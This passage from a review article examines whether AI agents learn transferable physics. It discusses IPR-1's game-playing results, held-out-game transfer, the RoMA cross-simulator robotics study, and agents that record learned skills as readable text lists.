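The results on the new games suggest that training helped in more than one way. The model's Pooltool score rose by a similar amount whichever set it had trained on, which would fit a general habit of trying something else after a failure. Its Angry Birds score rose by 21 points after training on PHYRE but by only 3 after training on I-PHYRE. PHYRE and Angry Birds both require the player to judge from a picture where a moving object should go, and this skill may have transferred. The skill could be physical knowledge or just a better ability to turn positions in a picture into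 numbers.

### A thousand video games

In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) used much more varied material. They collected 863 games for old consoles, 134 browser games and three modern commercial games, and recorded people playing each for about four minutes. Many of the games involve jumping, falling objects and collisions, but they look very different and have different controls.

The same button may make a character jump in one game and tilt the camera in another, so Zhang and colleagues replaced buttons with a learned vocabulary of 256 action codes, called PhysCode. A network assigns each action a code that helps to predict what comes next, using the movement in the picture after the action, the picture itself and a short description. Jumps in two different games can receive the same code.

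A forward model learns to predict the results of these codes, in the form of a reward and a summary of the coming frames rather than the frames themselves. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion weights, proposes eight short sequences of codes, and the forward model predicts where each would lead. Training makes Qwen3-VL more likely to propose sequences with better predicted results. During play, the system carries out the sequence with the best predicted result.

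The researchers measured three things on 200 games: how long the player survived, how many different situations it reached ("curiosity"), and how well it achieved the game's goal ("utility"). They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and people get 1. Several systems had a separate version for each aim, and the table shows the best score among them.

| Player | Survival | Curiosity | Utility |
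|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, before training | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, no game training | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| PPO | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| V-JEPA 2 (forward model) | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.19 |
| IPR | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.49 |

IPR was the only system that did reasonably well on all three measures, although PPO was better at achieving goals. The published abstract highlights that IPR surpasses GPT-5 overall, but IPR had trained on this collection of games and GPT-5 had not, so the comparison does not show which would do better on a new game.

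### Games left out of training

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues kept some games out of every stage of training. The main paper gives the number as 50, while the supplement mentions both 20 and 50. The researchers trained separate systems on different numbers of the other games, from a few tens to several hundred, keeping the mix of physical principles roughly the same. All three scores on the unseen games rose steadily with the number of training games, and the first additions helped most.

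Everything on the screen was new in this test, but most of the kinds of physics were familiar. The steady rise is good evidence that variety helps, though it is weaker evidence that the system had learned more physics, because games also share conventions. In many games, a player will score better by heading right, avoiding anything that moves and collecting shiny objects. IPR chooses its actions from the current frame and the goal, without a record of earlier failed attempts, so learning from those attempts is a less likely explanation for its improvement than it was for ICPRL's.

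In another experiment, more directly about physics, the researchers trained forward models on 20 games that shared one dominant mechanism, such as gravity, and tested their predictions on other games. Predictions were usually better when the new games relied on the same mechanism, though inertia was an exception. Training on games with a different viewpoint or genre tended to help, while training on games with different physical principles often made performance worse. The researchers compare this to interference in human learning, where an old habit gets in the way of a new one. Training on varied appearances apparently helped the network ignore irrelevant differences, but not recognise when a familiar law no longer applied.

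The action codes made little difference to prediction in new games. On ten unseen games, the average squared error was 0.0403 with PhysCode, 0.0418 with actions described in words and 0.0430 with raw buttons. PhysCode had the highest average absolute error of the three. The system also needs a table for each game that translates codes into buttons. Zhang and colleagues say they normally build this table from human play and short calibration sessions, but used no such calibration for the unseen games. They do not explain how the translation works for a game with new controls, which leaves some doubt about how much the system knew beforehand.

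### A different simulator

The three projects change the physics only partly or not at all. *RoMA* (November 2026), a robotics study, changed the physics engine as well as the tasks. It trained a robot controller on automatically generated scenes in one simulator, SAPIEN, then tested it on new tasks in two others, whose engines handle contact between objects differently. The controller completed 56 per cent of 3,000 trials in the first of these and 39 per cent of the tasks in the second.

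A rival called PEAR had trained on the standard version of the first set of tasks. In the second simulator, it completed only 22 per cent of the tasks overall and 3.5 per cent of the complex ones, compared with 23 per cent of the complex ones for *RoMA*. The researchers attribute PEAR's failure to the way it estimated distance. It had learned how many centimetres each pixel represents for one particular camera, and this rule no longer held when the camera changed. *RoMA*'s controller instead calculates positions from the camera's known geometry. Its advantage therefore comes partly from this calculation and partly from varied training, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well either controller had learned the physics of contact.

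### Skills written as text

When a network stores what it has learned in its weights, it is hard to tell whether it has learned physics or a good search strategy. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) had language models write down what they learned instead. Its benchmark, Interphyre, uses PHYRE-style levels but lets the model inspect the scene and run simulations before answering. PHYRE's designers would not allow this, so the scores are not comparable with those of the PHYRE networks.

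One model experiments with a level over several sessions. A second model compares the successful sessions with the failed ones and writes two lists, one of useful skills and one of common mistakes. The first model reads the most relevant entries before its next session, and no weights change. The lists are final before the test, which uses new versions of the same level.

On the two hardest levels, models working without these aids almost never succeeded. With the lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83 and 96 per cent of the new versions, and GPT-6 Astra solved 100 and 76 per cent. These results show generalisation within a template. To test generalisation to a different design, Chandra and colleagues gave a model the combined lists from easier levels and tested it on a level with a catapult. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a model with the same simulation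 tools but no lists.

The system wrote the lists for itself in a form that anyone can read. The list for the catapult level records that dropping the object from a low height gives the longest throw, and how far the landing point shifts when the height changes. This is physical knowledge, though it applies to one machine. Under another entry, the model should keep halving the range instead of adjusting in equal steps when a small adjustment moves the landing point a long way. That is advice about searching, and it would be useful in any puzzle with the same kind of sensitivity. Researchers could remove one kind of entry from the transferred lists and rerun the catapult test to measure how much of the rise from 11 to 44 per cent comes from physics and how much from better trial and error.
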